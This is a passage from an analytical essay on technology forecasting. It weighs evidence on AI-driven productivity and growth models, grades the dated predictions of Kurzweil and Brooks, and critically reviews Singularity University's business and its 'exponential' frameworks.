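Some economists think faster growth has already begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a lab at Stanford, believes American productivity growth doubled in 2025. He explains this with a "J-curve", in which a major new technology lowers measured productivity at first, while companies reorganise around it, and the benefits come later. His lab's tracker still rated productivity growth as neutral five months afterwards. That rating is compatible with his claim, because one good year can fall within the normal range. American productivity also grew quickly between 1996 and 2004 and then slowed again.

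Fortune (2026) also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that output in the information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. His conclusion that AI was making a large contribution is plausible for those industries, but they are the ones most likely to adopt AI early.

Usage figures suggest a smaller effect across the whole economy. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. Those extra hours would have raised national productivity by one percentage point only if people had become more than 60 per cent more productive in them. This is only a rough check, because better tools could also have raised output in the hours that already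 involved AI.

Companies are spending as if they expect much more. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. They calculate that investment on this scale implies the firms see a chance of a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. These expectations could be wrong, since firms also invested heavily in telecommunications just before the crash of 2000.

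### More researchers for the same growth

If Kurzweil's law is right, a fixed number of researchers with ever better tools should be able to keep progress going at a steady percentage rate, or even speed it up. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Moore's law was the best example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". Chip density had kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same pattern in crop yields and in treatments for cancer and heart disease, where research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year. Across the whole American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat,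 so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

These figures depend on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they say their paper's title would have been more accurate if it had asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A chip engineer today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, but a smaller percentage of the total. So Kurzweil may be right that better tools help. But even though chip designers had much better computers every few years, the industry still needed 18 times as many people to keep transistor counts growing at the same percentage rate.

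The philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If ideas get harder to find, a machine that keeps improving itself will also face harder problems, and its progress may slow down. Thorstad gives five reasons for thinking that the growth assumptions behind the singularity are too ambitious, including this one, physical limits, and the bottlenecks that appear when one part of a process improves much faster than the rest. Thorstad also argues that the claim is extraordinary and that its supporters have not provided the strong evidence it needs.

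### If machines do the research

The usual reply is that Bloom's figures describe research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. Davidson attributes the great acceleration in world output growth over the past 10,000 years to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and so more output. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if the economy could turn output into more researchers by building computers to run them.

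By Bloom's figures, each two-year doubling of chip density needed about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If software did all the research and its capacity doubled whenever density did, the research force would double while the task grew by only 14 per cent. The next doubling would then take about 14 months, and the one after that about eight. If this pattern continued, density would become infinite in less than five years.

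The same feedback is too weak for the economy as a whole. At 2 per cent growth, productivity doubles in 35 years. Over that time, the research needed to sustain the growth rises about sixfold, so doubling the number of researchers would not be enough.

That changes if machines can also do all the work of production, because the economy can then reinvest its output in ever more machines. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models and concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that automating research as well would make growth accelerate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for data. In its model, accumulating either data or capital alone gives finite growth, but accumulating both makes output infinite in a finite time.

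*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites such models as a reason to take rapid acceleration seriously. It also cites a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined twelve arguments on both sides and gave even odds that AI would make growth about ten times faster by the end of the century.

These results all depend heavily on the assumption that AI does all the work of research or production. AI already does part of the work of AI research, but if even a small part of research or production still has to wait for people, factories or experiments, that part will increasingly limit overall speed. Even if a machine could design a cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to find out whether it helped patients live longer.

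## Dated predictions and how they turned out

Predictions with dates are easier to check than the claim that progress as a whole has accelerated, which depends on what one counts as progress. Kurzweil made hundreds of dated predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two years have passed, but the people who have graded his predictions disagree widely about how well he did.

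The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the dates in most forecasts about robots and self-driving cars were much too early. He published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since.

### Six scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil has twice graded the predictions for 2009 that he made in one of his books. The first time he counted 108 predictions, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* he called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct". The second time, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct (he expected them to come true within a year or two), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

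Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and graded as many as they liked. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine people made 531 judgements, of which 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false". A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly, but its members chose which statements to grade and could see each other's answers, so their result is less reliable.

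In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers who made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil's predictions their lowest score. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, he graded a Wikipedia list of the predictions and found 7 per cent of them accurate.

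| Grader | What they graded | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | Not comparable |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
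| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% | Not comparable |

### Why the graders disagree

Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct. His evidence included hearing aids and a running shoe with a processor in the sole, but also phones in shirt pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and he expected multi-core processors to make up the rest because he treated each one as several computers.

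Armstrong tried to rule out this kind of generosity. In instructions published in a second part of *Assessing Kurzweil*, he told graders to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. An investor who believed the prediction about clothing would probably have bought shares in the wrong companies.

Graders also disagree about how much lateness matters. Kurzweil argues that he specified his predictions by decade, so being a few years off hardly matters. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. One critic called this "laughably wrong", and Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building such a machine for 2012. The error looks smaller when measured in years than in speed. IBM's design was nearly eight times as fast as the best computer of late 2010, but that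 gap is only about three years' growth if speed doubles every year. Three years is still a serious error for Kurzweil, because he took up forecasting to get the timing of his inventions right.

Armstrong counted Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as correct if they came true up to two years late. For the later set, Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told graders to count only what was true in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. With one extra year, at least two more predictions would have counted as correct, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. The technology had been good enough for years, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic prevented it.

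Scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. On Armstrong's list this is two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a forecast whose only bold part had failed scored 50 per cent. Another reader, who gave credit only when every part of a prediction was basically right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 per cent.

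Easy predictions count as much as hard ones. The volunteers' top-rated prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends it because many people in 1999 expected something closer to utopia, but it was much easier to get right than most of the others. Many of the predictions also depend on the same growth in computing power, so ten correct predictions may be evidence for only one good idea.

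Luu's score of 7 per cent for Kurzweil is hard to compare with the other assessments because Luu's list covers several books, but it is more useful alongside the scores he gave other people. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, and the programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about his own industry, 50 per cent. Luu's main complaint about Kurzweil is that he extends exponential growth into almost every field and keeps doing so after it fails.

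The 42 per cent from Armstrong's nine volunteers is probably the fairest score for the 2009 predictions, because the volunteers assessed them in random order under rules written in advance. Armstrong thinks even 30 per cent beats chance, which is plausible for statements this specific. But nobody has had the same graders assess a comparable list from another 1999 forecaster, so it is unclear how good the score is.

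### A laptop, a hologram and a translating telephone

Some of Kurzweil's predictions were plainly right. When most computers still sat on desks, he wrote that by 2009 individuals would "primarily use portable computers". The research firm iSuppli found that worldwide laptop sales passed desktop sales for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Use lags behind sales, so many people still worked mainly at a desktop in 2009. But laptops were gaining fast, and the prediction holds if smartphones count as computers.

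His predictions about virtual reality did much worse. He wrote that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn at the eye, and that a caller could be fooled about whether the other person was physically present. Every volunteer who graded these statements marked them false. Video calls did become routine, but on flat screens. Cheap computing was not enough, because a convincing display also has to be light, comfortable and something people want to wear for a phone call. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that, across the list, Kurzweil tended to expect too much change in hardware and biology and was considerably better on software.

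The translating telephone is harder to judge. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use speech-to-speech translation by 2009. He concedes that no such product was on sale as late as June of that year, but a Spanish–English iPhone app called Jibbigo appeared in October. A Japanese version later topped Japan's app chart within days of its launch. Kurzweil argues that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. That is true, but the chart ranking shows that people downloaded the app, not that they commonly used it to talk. The same reader of Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only in the previous few years. By that standard, Kurzweil correctly predicted the product but expected its common use roughly a decade too early.

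Other readers have suggested that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 generally describe 2019 fairly well. His predictions for 2019 should come true in 2029 if he is always ten years early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999. Armstrong has suggested grading them again in both years.

### The 2029 date

Kurzweil's most important prediction has not yet come due. In 1999 he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who questioned it in writing could not tell it from a person. The rules call for two-hour interviews, which makes the test much harder than a short chat.

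In December 2026, with three years to go, Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks plausible. AI systems already outperform most people at many writing, mathematics and programming tasks, but they still make mistakes that a careful person would not, and robots are still clumsy. Whether people think Kurzweil was right in 2029 may well depend on which of these abilities they count as part of "human-level."

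It is less clear how early 2029 looked in 1999. Kurzweil says his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, though he has an obvious interest in remembering it that way. Kapor was at least willing to bet against him. But 2029 was not eccentric among published dates, since Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence ran to 2030. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, which is consistent with 2029.

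In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins their bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct. If the alternative was "not for centuries", his clearly was. The argument works for one large claim about whether something is possible at all, but less well for 147 predictions about products ten years away, because few critics were saying "never" about those.

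### Brooks and the virtues of "no earlier than"

The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims, has the highest score in Luu's review, 100 per cent. Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot and has worked in AI since 1976, has some of the same advantage because he gave most of his predictions in the form "no earlier than" a certain year. He gave some in the form "by" a certain year, and a few as "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, when he will be 95.

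Comparing percentage scores for Brooks and Kurzweil would tell us little, because Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions succeed if nothing happens, while Kurzweil's fail. Brooks was still taking a risk, because large companies were promising the opposite. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

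His own forecasts for cars have mostly held. He said driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the Google company that leads the field, served five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also said electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent.

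One of Brooks's predictions looks wrong. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He says Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years earlier, but he does not count it because remote staff can tell a car what to do when it gets stuck and because the cars often don't stop exactly where he wants. The service's dependence on those staff was clear during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when so many cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions.

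But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his latest scoring, from July 2026, Brooks agrees to count Waymo's taxis as driverless for the 50-city prediction, which is correct under either definition. He keeps the strict definition for the 2032 prediction, which would be wrong under the looser one. Most passengers who get into a car with nobody at the wheel would say he was too pessimistic.

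In the same post, Brooks settles seven predictions early and leaves 19 open. Two of the seven are about robots. He predicted that before 2028 none would help elderly people with a range of physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He says he has seen no convincing demonstration of either. He is not a neutral judge of humanoid robots, since his current company sells a wheeled one, but he is right that a rehearsed dance on a flat floor is poor evidence that a machine can cope with the stairs in someone's home. He now thinks he was too hopeful about research on care for the elderly.

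Brooks did worse at predicting AI that needs no body. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published the idea. Large language models fit the dates, and the paper behind them appeared in 2017. His own verdict on whether he saw them coming is "No and yes", which is a little generous because language models are a form of deep learning, not a successor to it. At the start of 2023 he still expected the next big thing to combine neural networks with symbolic logic. His 2018 list also has no entry for programs that write software, the use of language models in which he now sees real progress.

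He forecast a conversational agent that would keep track of long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns, with a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and a product in 2025. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, arguing that language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are processing. That judgment seems harsh, since by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, though it looked them up rather than learning from them.

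Brooks's other large surprise, by his own account, was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. SpaceX had launched it a total of 46 times when he wrote his list, and 582 times eight years later. The total grew by about 37 per cent a year, doubling every 2.2 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law in a heavy industry.

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames bad forecasts on confusing the speeds of different processes. He thinks a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that deployment has its own timescale. This explains his success in predicting the progress of cars and robots, which companies have to build, insure and repair one at a time. It also helps explain why chatbots, which run on phones and computers people already owned, spread so much faster. Brooks made this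 point about conversational agents in 2018, when he noted that smart speakers were already in people's homes.

### Do forecasters expect the singularity just in time?

Critics link dates like Kurzweil's to the forecaster's own lifespan. In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

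Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 95 predictions, the earliest from the 1950s, and could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that death, about nine would have done so by chance. The database therefore gives the law very little support, although 55 cases are too few to rule out a weak effect.

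Armstrong and Sotala found slightly better evidence for a different habit, predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years off is close enough to make the work seem urgent, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. The experts' dates also differed from one another by decades, which suggests that expertise did little to improve their predictions.

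Kurzweil chose 2029 when it was thirty years away, which is outside the range forecasters favour most. The date still fits Kelly's law rather well, since he was born in 1948 and an American man of his age could expect to live into his late seventies. He has kept to that date, but he has moved his forecast about survival. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, which would let people extend their lives indefinitely. He put the gain at that time at almost half a year annually, but Luu points out that the American figure was about 0.2 years. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to around 2029.

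## Singularity University and the business of exponential thinking

Kurzweil became chancellor of Singularity University in 2009, the year the first of his dated predictions fell due. The school taught people to act on such forecasts. It opened that June at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, near Google's headquarters, as a nonprofit with a summer course for people who hoped to end hunger and poverty. Within five years it had become a company that charged executives more than $10,000 for a week of lectures.

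### From summer school to company

The idea for Singularity University came from Peter Diamandis, whose X Prize Foundation awards large prizes for technical feats such as private spaceflight. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, he thought of it while reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Another model was the International Space University, which he helped found in 1987 and which grew from an odd summer course into an accredited institution.

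NASA (2009) announced the lease in February and listed the director of Ames among the school's founders. The agency then clarified that the director had hosted the founders' conference on 20 September 2008, but that no NASA employee helped run the school or had a financial interest in it. NASA was only the school's landlord, though its address must have helped with recruitment.

More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places, according to The Irish Times' *Saviours of mankind?*, a report from the campus. The nine-week course cost $25,000, including room and board. Students spent three weeks on an introduction to ten fields, three weeks on a subject new to them and three weeks on a project meant to improve the lives of a billion people within ten years. Google gave $250,000, and Cisco, Genentech, Nokia and Autodesk later joined it as "corporate founders".

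Diamandis told the same reporter that he was "not promoting or predicting what people might call 'the Singularity'". He used the word as a catch-all for exponentially growing technologies with powerful effects. This definition made the school much easier to sell, because a manager can worry about cheap sensors without believing in superintelligence.

By 2013 the summer course had produced about 45 start-ups. None from the first class reached a billion people in its first ten years. Getaround, a car-sharing firm and one of the better-known start-ups, closed its American service in 2025.

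Executive courses were part of the plan from the start and cost far more per week than the summer program, whose students paid about $2,800 a week. KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singularity University* describes Fortune 500 executives and defence officials paying $12,000 for a week, and by 2017 the price was $14,000. The Daily Beast's *Singularity University*, an account of two days in one of these courses, reports 98 executives from 44 countries. Their fees came to nearly $1.4 million.

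In 2012 the school's leaders planned to turn it into a benefit corporation, a company that commits to a social purpose as well as profit. Higher Ed Dive reported that the school had also gained the power to demand part-ownership of software its students wrote. Some faculty feared this would stop people from sharing ideas. The new company, Singularity Education Group, took over the name "Singularity University" in 2013, although the school has never been accredited and grants no degrees.

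### The six Ds

The courses taught Kurzweil's argument in a form that managers could apply to their own industries. Diamandis called this version the six Ds, and he usually illustrates it with photography.

1. *Digitized.* Once engineers can turn a product into data, it improves along with computers. In 1975 a Kodak engineer built a digital camera that recorded 0.01 megapixels.
2. *Deceptive.* The first doublings are too small to notice. Five of them take 0.01 megapixels only to 0.32, which is still a poor photograph.
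3. *Disruptive.* Five more doublings give over 10 megapixels, and the new product starts to destroy the market for the old one.
4. *Demonetized.* Customers stop paying for film and developing, because another digital picture costs almost nothing.
5. *Dematerialized.* The camera disappears as a separate object and becomes part of a phone.
6. *Democratized.* Billions of people can take and share pictures.

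This is a fair history of photography, but the lesson usually drawn from Kodak is too simple. HuffPost's *You Can Manufacture What You Desire* compares Kodak at its height, with 144,000 employees and a market value of $10 billion, with Instagram, which it says reached the same value with 13 employees. Instagram did have 13 employees in 2012, but Facebook agreed to buy it for about $1 billion. The comparison also leaves out the people who made the phones, networks and data centres that Instagram relied on. Kodak was not completely misled during the deceptive phase either, since in 2005 it sold more digital cameras in the United States than any other company. Its trouble was that digital cameras earned much less than film, which supports the fourth D, demonetization, better than the second, deception.

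The six Ds have a serious gap as a forecasting method because they include no doubling time or ceiling, so they don't help a manager tell a technology in its deceptive phase from one that will stay small. Exponential growth doubles from the beginning, although HuffPost writes that it stays hidden "before it starts doubling". A manager could therefore check whether a small market is doubling steadily, and the framework would be more useful if it required this.

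3D printing shows why the measurement matters. It starts from a digital file, so the first D applies. The head of 3D Systems, a leading printer maker, lectured on the course that KQED visited. Diamandis told the 2017 executives that cheap printers would largely replace manufacturing. 3D Systems' share price peaked in January 2014 and fell by more than 90 per cent in two years. Factories now use 3D printers for prototypes and specialised parts, but a printer still has to melt plastic or metal layer by layer, and that step does not double in speed every two years. The courses also used measured cost curves, such as those for solar panels and genome sequencing, which are much better evidence.

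Some of Singularity University's teaching gave specific dates, as in the year-by-year list it issued in 2018, which Tedesco (2022) quotes in *Express Yourself!*. The table also includes a promise that Diamandis made to the executives in 2017.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI in daily life | 2018 | Common from about 2023 |
| Medical diagnosis by AI | 2020 | In use for some conditions; American regulators authorised a system for eye disease in 2018 |
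| Flying cars in big cities | 2020 | Did not happen |
| 100,000 people using vertical take-off craft in Los Angeles, Tokyo, São Paulo and London | 2026 | Did not happen |
| Self-driving cars end all driving deaths | About 2027 | About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024 |

The forecasts about software came true, though one did so late, and those about vehicles have failed or are about to fail. Diamandis also expected AI to surpass the best doctors, and it now often does on written cases. His prediction that excellent medical care would become essentially free has not come true.

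Tedesco, a historian in Rio de Janeiro, is less interested in whether the list's predictions are accurate than in how they affect readers. The list ends in 2038, when it predicts everyday life will no longer be recognisable. Anyone who believes that will find a four-year degree slow and a three-day course sensible. Singularity University opened a branch in São Paulo that sold such courses.

### The tenfold organisation

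Salim Ismail, the school's first executive director, extended the argument from products to companies. In *Exponential Organizations* (2014), he and two co-authors claimed that a company can now grow as fast as its technology. They defined an exponential organisation as one with at least ten times the impact of its peers, achieved through new ways of organising that use accelerating technologies. They said such an organisation has a "massive transformative purpose" and some of ten attributes, such as temporary staff, borrowed assets, algorithms and small independent teams.

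Ismail's own organisation later found a flaw in the definition. OpenExO's *What's an ExO?* asks "10x of what?" and gives a 2023 version that requires a tenfold "performance increase" over other companies. That still doesn't specify what to measure. The new version also makes part of the claim true by definition, since a company that fails to outperform its peers does not count as exponential.

The claim can be tested only with a score that doesn't depend on a company's results, and Ismail's group has one. Its survey has 21 questions about how a company works, each worth up to four points. In 2015 the group scored the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and later compared the ten highest scorers with the ten lowest. In *How exponential organizations outcompete(d) their traditional counterparts (in the past eight years)?*, Kristóf and Nagpal (2024) report that between 2014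 and 2021 the top ten had 2.6 times better revenue growth, 6.8 times higher profitability and 40 times higher shareholder returns. They conclude that the results validate the model.

The figure of 40 is much less dramatic than it sounds. In an interview reproduced in Pereira's *Breakthrough Data*, Ismail describes it as a comparison of compound annual growth rates. Suppose one group of shares returns 20 per cent a year and another returns 0.5 per cent. The first rate is 40 times the second, but after eight years $1,000 would have grown to about $4,300 in the first group and $1,040 in the second, a fourfold difference. If the weaker group had returned 1 per cent, the ratio of the rates would have halved to 20, although its investors would have been only about $40 richer. In the same interview, Ismail says that the top ten were worth five times as much as the bottom ten at the start and 16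 times as much seven years later. Their relative value therefore grew about 3.2-fold, a substantial increase but far less than 40-fold.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a company's organisation from the effect of its industry. Technology companies filled the top of the ranking, and natural-resource companies filled the bottom. The price of oil collapsed soon after the study period began, while technology shares boomed, so a list sorted by industry alone would have given a similar result. In 2022, the year after the study ended, American energy shares returned more than 60 per cent and technology shares lost more than a quarter of their value, though technology has since recovered. A better test would compare high and low scorers within the same industry, and someone independent would run it, since Nagpal trains companies in the method.

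Ismail says the model came from studying about 200 of the world's most successful start-ups. Without a matching group of failures, nobody can tell whether the ten attributes cause success, because many failed start-ups also used temporary staff and small teams. OpenExO's *The ExO Top 100* has the same weakness. It reports a 46.6-fold rise in the valuation of young companies that OpenExO chose after much of that rise had happened.

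Ismail has also predicted that by the end of this decade, organisations that don't work on these principles "just won't survive".

### Azhar's exponential gap

Azeem Azhar, a British technology analyst and investor, makes a more guarded case in *The Exponential Age* (2021). Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate* (2021) lists the four technologies he expects to define the coming decades: computing, renewable energy, biotechnology and 3D printing. He sets a modest standard for rapid improvement. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Exponential Age Quotes*, his example is a technology that improves by 10 per cent a year and is about 2.6 times better after ten years. At that rate it doubles in just over seven years, much more slowly than Moore's law.

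In *A tech evangelist with soul*, Flint writes that Azhar also prefers Wright's law to Moore's. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so progress depends on people continuing to make and buy the product, a condition the six Ds don't include.

His main idea is that laws, companies and customs tend to change at a linear rate while technology changes exponentially. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Exponential Age*, he calls the growing distance between them the "exponential gap". Suppose a technology and the law that governs it both start at 1 and improve by a tenth in the first year. If the law then gains the same amount each year while the technology keeps growing by 10%, the technology stands at about 2.6 and the law at 2 after ten years. After thirty years they stand at about 17 and 4.

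However, there is no unit for measuring legal progress, and institutions rarely change at a steady rate. They often do nothing for years and then change suddenly. For example, American regulators authorised a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) adds that institutions have lagged behind technology since the Industrial Revolution.

Azhar answered, in an interview with Baillie Gifford (2021), that today's technologies improve faster than steam engines did and sustain that pace for decades. They also spread faster. The telephone and the car each took more than fifty years to reach three-quarters of Americans, mobile phones and the internet took 25, and smartphones took fewer than ten. The comparison somewhat favors smartphones, because their figure leaves out the early models of the 1990s and buyers already had mobile networks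 to connect to.

Azhar is right that regulators often fall behind, and the evidence for faster adoption is good, but he has not shown that the lag itself grows exponentially. His version still gives governments a role, because he thinks better institutions can close the gap even though he doubts that anyone can slow the technology. The executives in Diamandis's audience, by contrast, learned mainly how to get their own companies through the upheaval.

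### Why executives paid

Diamandis told the executives in 2017 that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero". This forecast creates a worry that the rest of the course offers to relieve. The executives sent in questions by phone and voted on them, and a popular one was how people could stay relevant. Diamandis suggested hiring "half a dozen 23-year-olds". In *Digitization*, an article for the school's website, Wicher (2019) reports that business leaders who hear about the six Ds soon ask how to stay relevant, and then where to start.

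The audience also had reason to expect to be among the winners. Diamandis predicted a world of "super-haves and haves", in which everyone escapes poverty and the richest travel to Mars. When he mentioned a clinic that charged $25,000 for eight hours of personalised medicine, several listeners showed interest. His talk of "technological socialism" upset no one. The Daily Beast's reporter found speakers "cheerfully apocalyptic", and after two days among them began to think their utopia might be possible.

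Other customers probably came to meet their fellow attendees. In 2014 an official of the school registered four political fundraising committees and told the Center for Public Integrity that "a number of millionaires and billionaires" came through the school's courses (*Tech super PAC startups could tap billions*, 2014). The school said within days that it had not authorised the committees, and the official closed them, but nobody disputed the description of the clientele.

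An executive did not have to believe much of this to attend, because a good survey of new technology can be worth the money even if half the forecasts are wrong. The fee was $14,000, which a company with a billion dollars in annual sales takes in about every seven minutes, so it was cheap insurance against missing the next technology like the digital camera. Ismail gave a modest defence of the school in 2009, telling The Irish Times that just bringing people up to date on so many advances would be an accomplishment.

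### Allegations, cuts and an outbreak

In February 2018 a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported allegations of sexual misconduct, theft and discrimination at the school, some from its nonprofit years. It also reported that Google had ended its annual grant of $1.5 million. Orlotti (2018) adds that the school had dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff.

The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He said many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and people who had since left. He said the school did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant. He also said that the school had decided to postpone and redesign the summer course months before Google acted, that the 14 employees had lost their jobs because of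 that decision, and that Google still supported another of the school's programmes.

Both accounts report that Google gave less money, but they give different reasons. Wikipedia's *Singularity University* describes the grant as a two-year agreement from 2015 that made the summer course free and paid about half its costs, so the grant may have been close to ending anyway. The course stopped in 2018, while the executive programme continued and new investors put $32 million into the company.

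In November 2019 the company announced further staff cuts, and Nail left after eight years in charge, according to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The company also gave up its NASA campus that year.

In early 2021, Abundance360, a members' programme that Diamandis runs within Singularity, held its annual summit near Los Angeles during a local stay-at-home order. MIT Technology Review reported that few people wore masks and that the meeting caused an outbreak of COVID-19. The magazine also alleged that the organisers then offered attendees treatments that a Stanford professor of law and medicine called quackery. Diamandis apologised on his blog, writing that he had wrongly expected frequent testing to keep the group safe.

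### The business in 2026

Singularity, as the company now calls itself, charges $15,900 for a five-day course at a hotel in Mountain View. The next course, in May 2027, has room for 120 people. Nail is one of the lecturers. The company counts more than 15,000 graduates of the programme and says that 92 per cent of participants felt it had helped them personally or professionally. That figure indicates high customer satisfaction but is weak evidence of whether participants' companies did better.

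A full course now brings in about $1.9 million, up from $1.4 million in 2017, or a little under 4 per cent a year. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, a podcaster who writes as Socrates (2015) complained that Singularity University was not about the singularity, was not a university and was not an exponential organisation. Nail phoned to tell him that some of his points were good and some bad, without specifying which. The company's prices and class sizes support at least his claim that it was not an exponential organisation.

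Local partners run summits under the Singularity name in several countries. The one in Johannesburg in October 2026 drew more than 1,500 delegates, according to a sponsored article by its organiser in the Mail & Guardian (2026). Google's cloud business was among the sponsors. The organiser advised choosing one problem, recording a baseline and measuring what improves, which is more careful than anything in the six Ds.

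Diamandis reaches a larger audience through his podcast, *Moonshots*, on which Ismail appears regularly. He still runs the Abundance360 summit every March and has promised to continue until 2038, the year when daily life was supposed to become unrecognisable.

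## Solar power, genome sequencing and disk storage: extrapolation put to the test

Solar panels and genome sequencing were some of the better evidence in Singularity University's courses, because anyone could check their costs. Solar power is the clearest case outside computing in which extending an exponential trend was more accurate than the official forecasts. The same method did worse with sequencing, disk storage, aircraft and medicines.

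### Solar forecasts, too low and then too high

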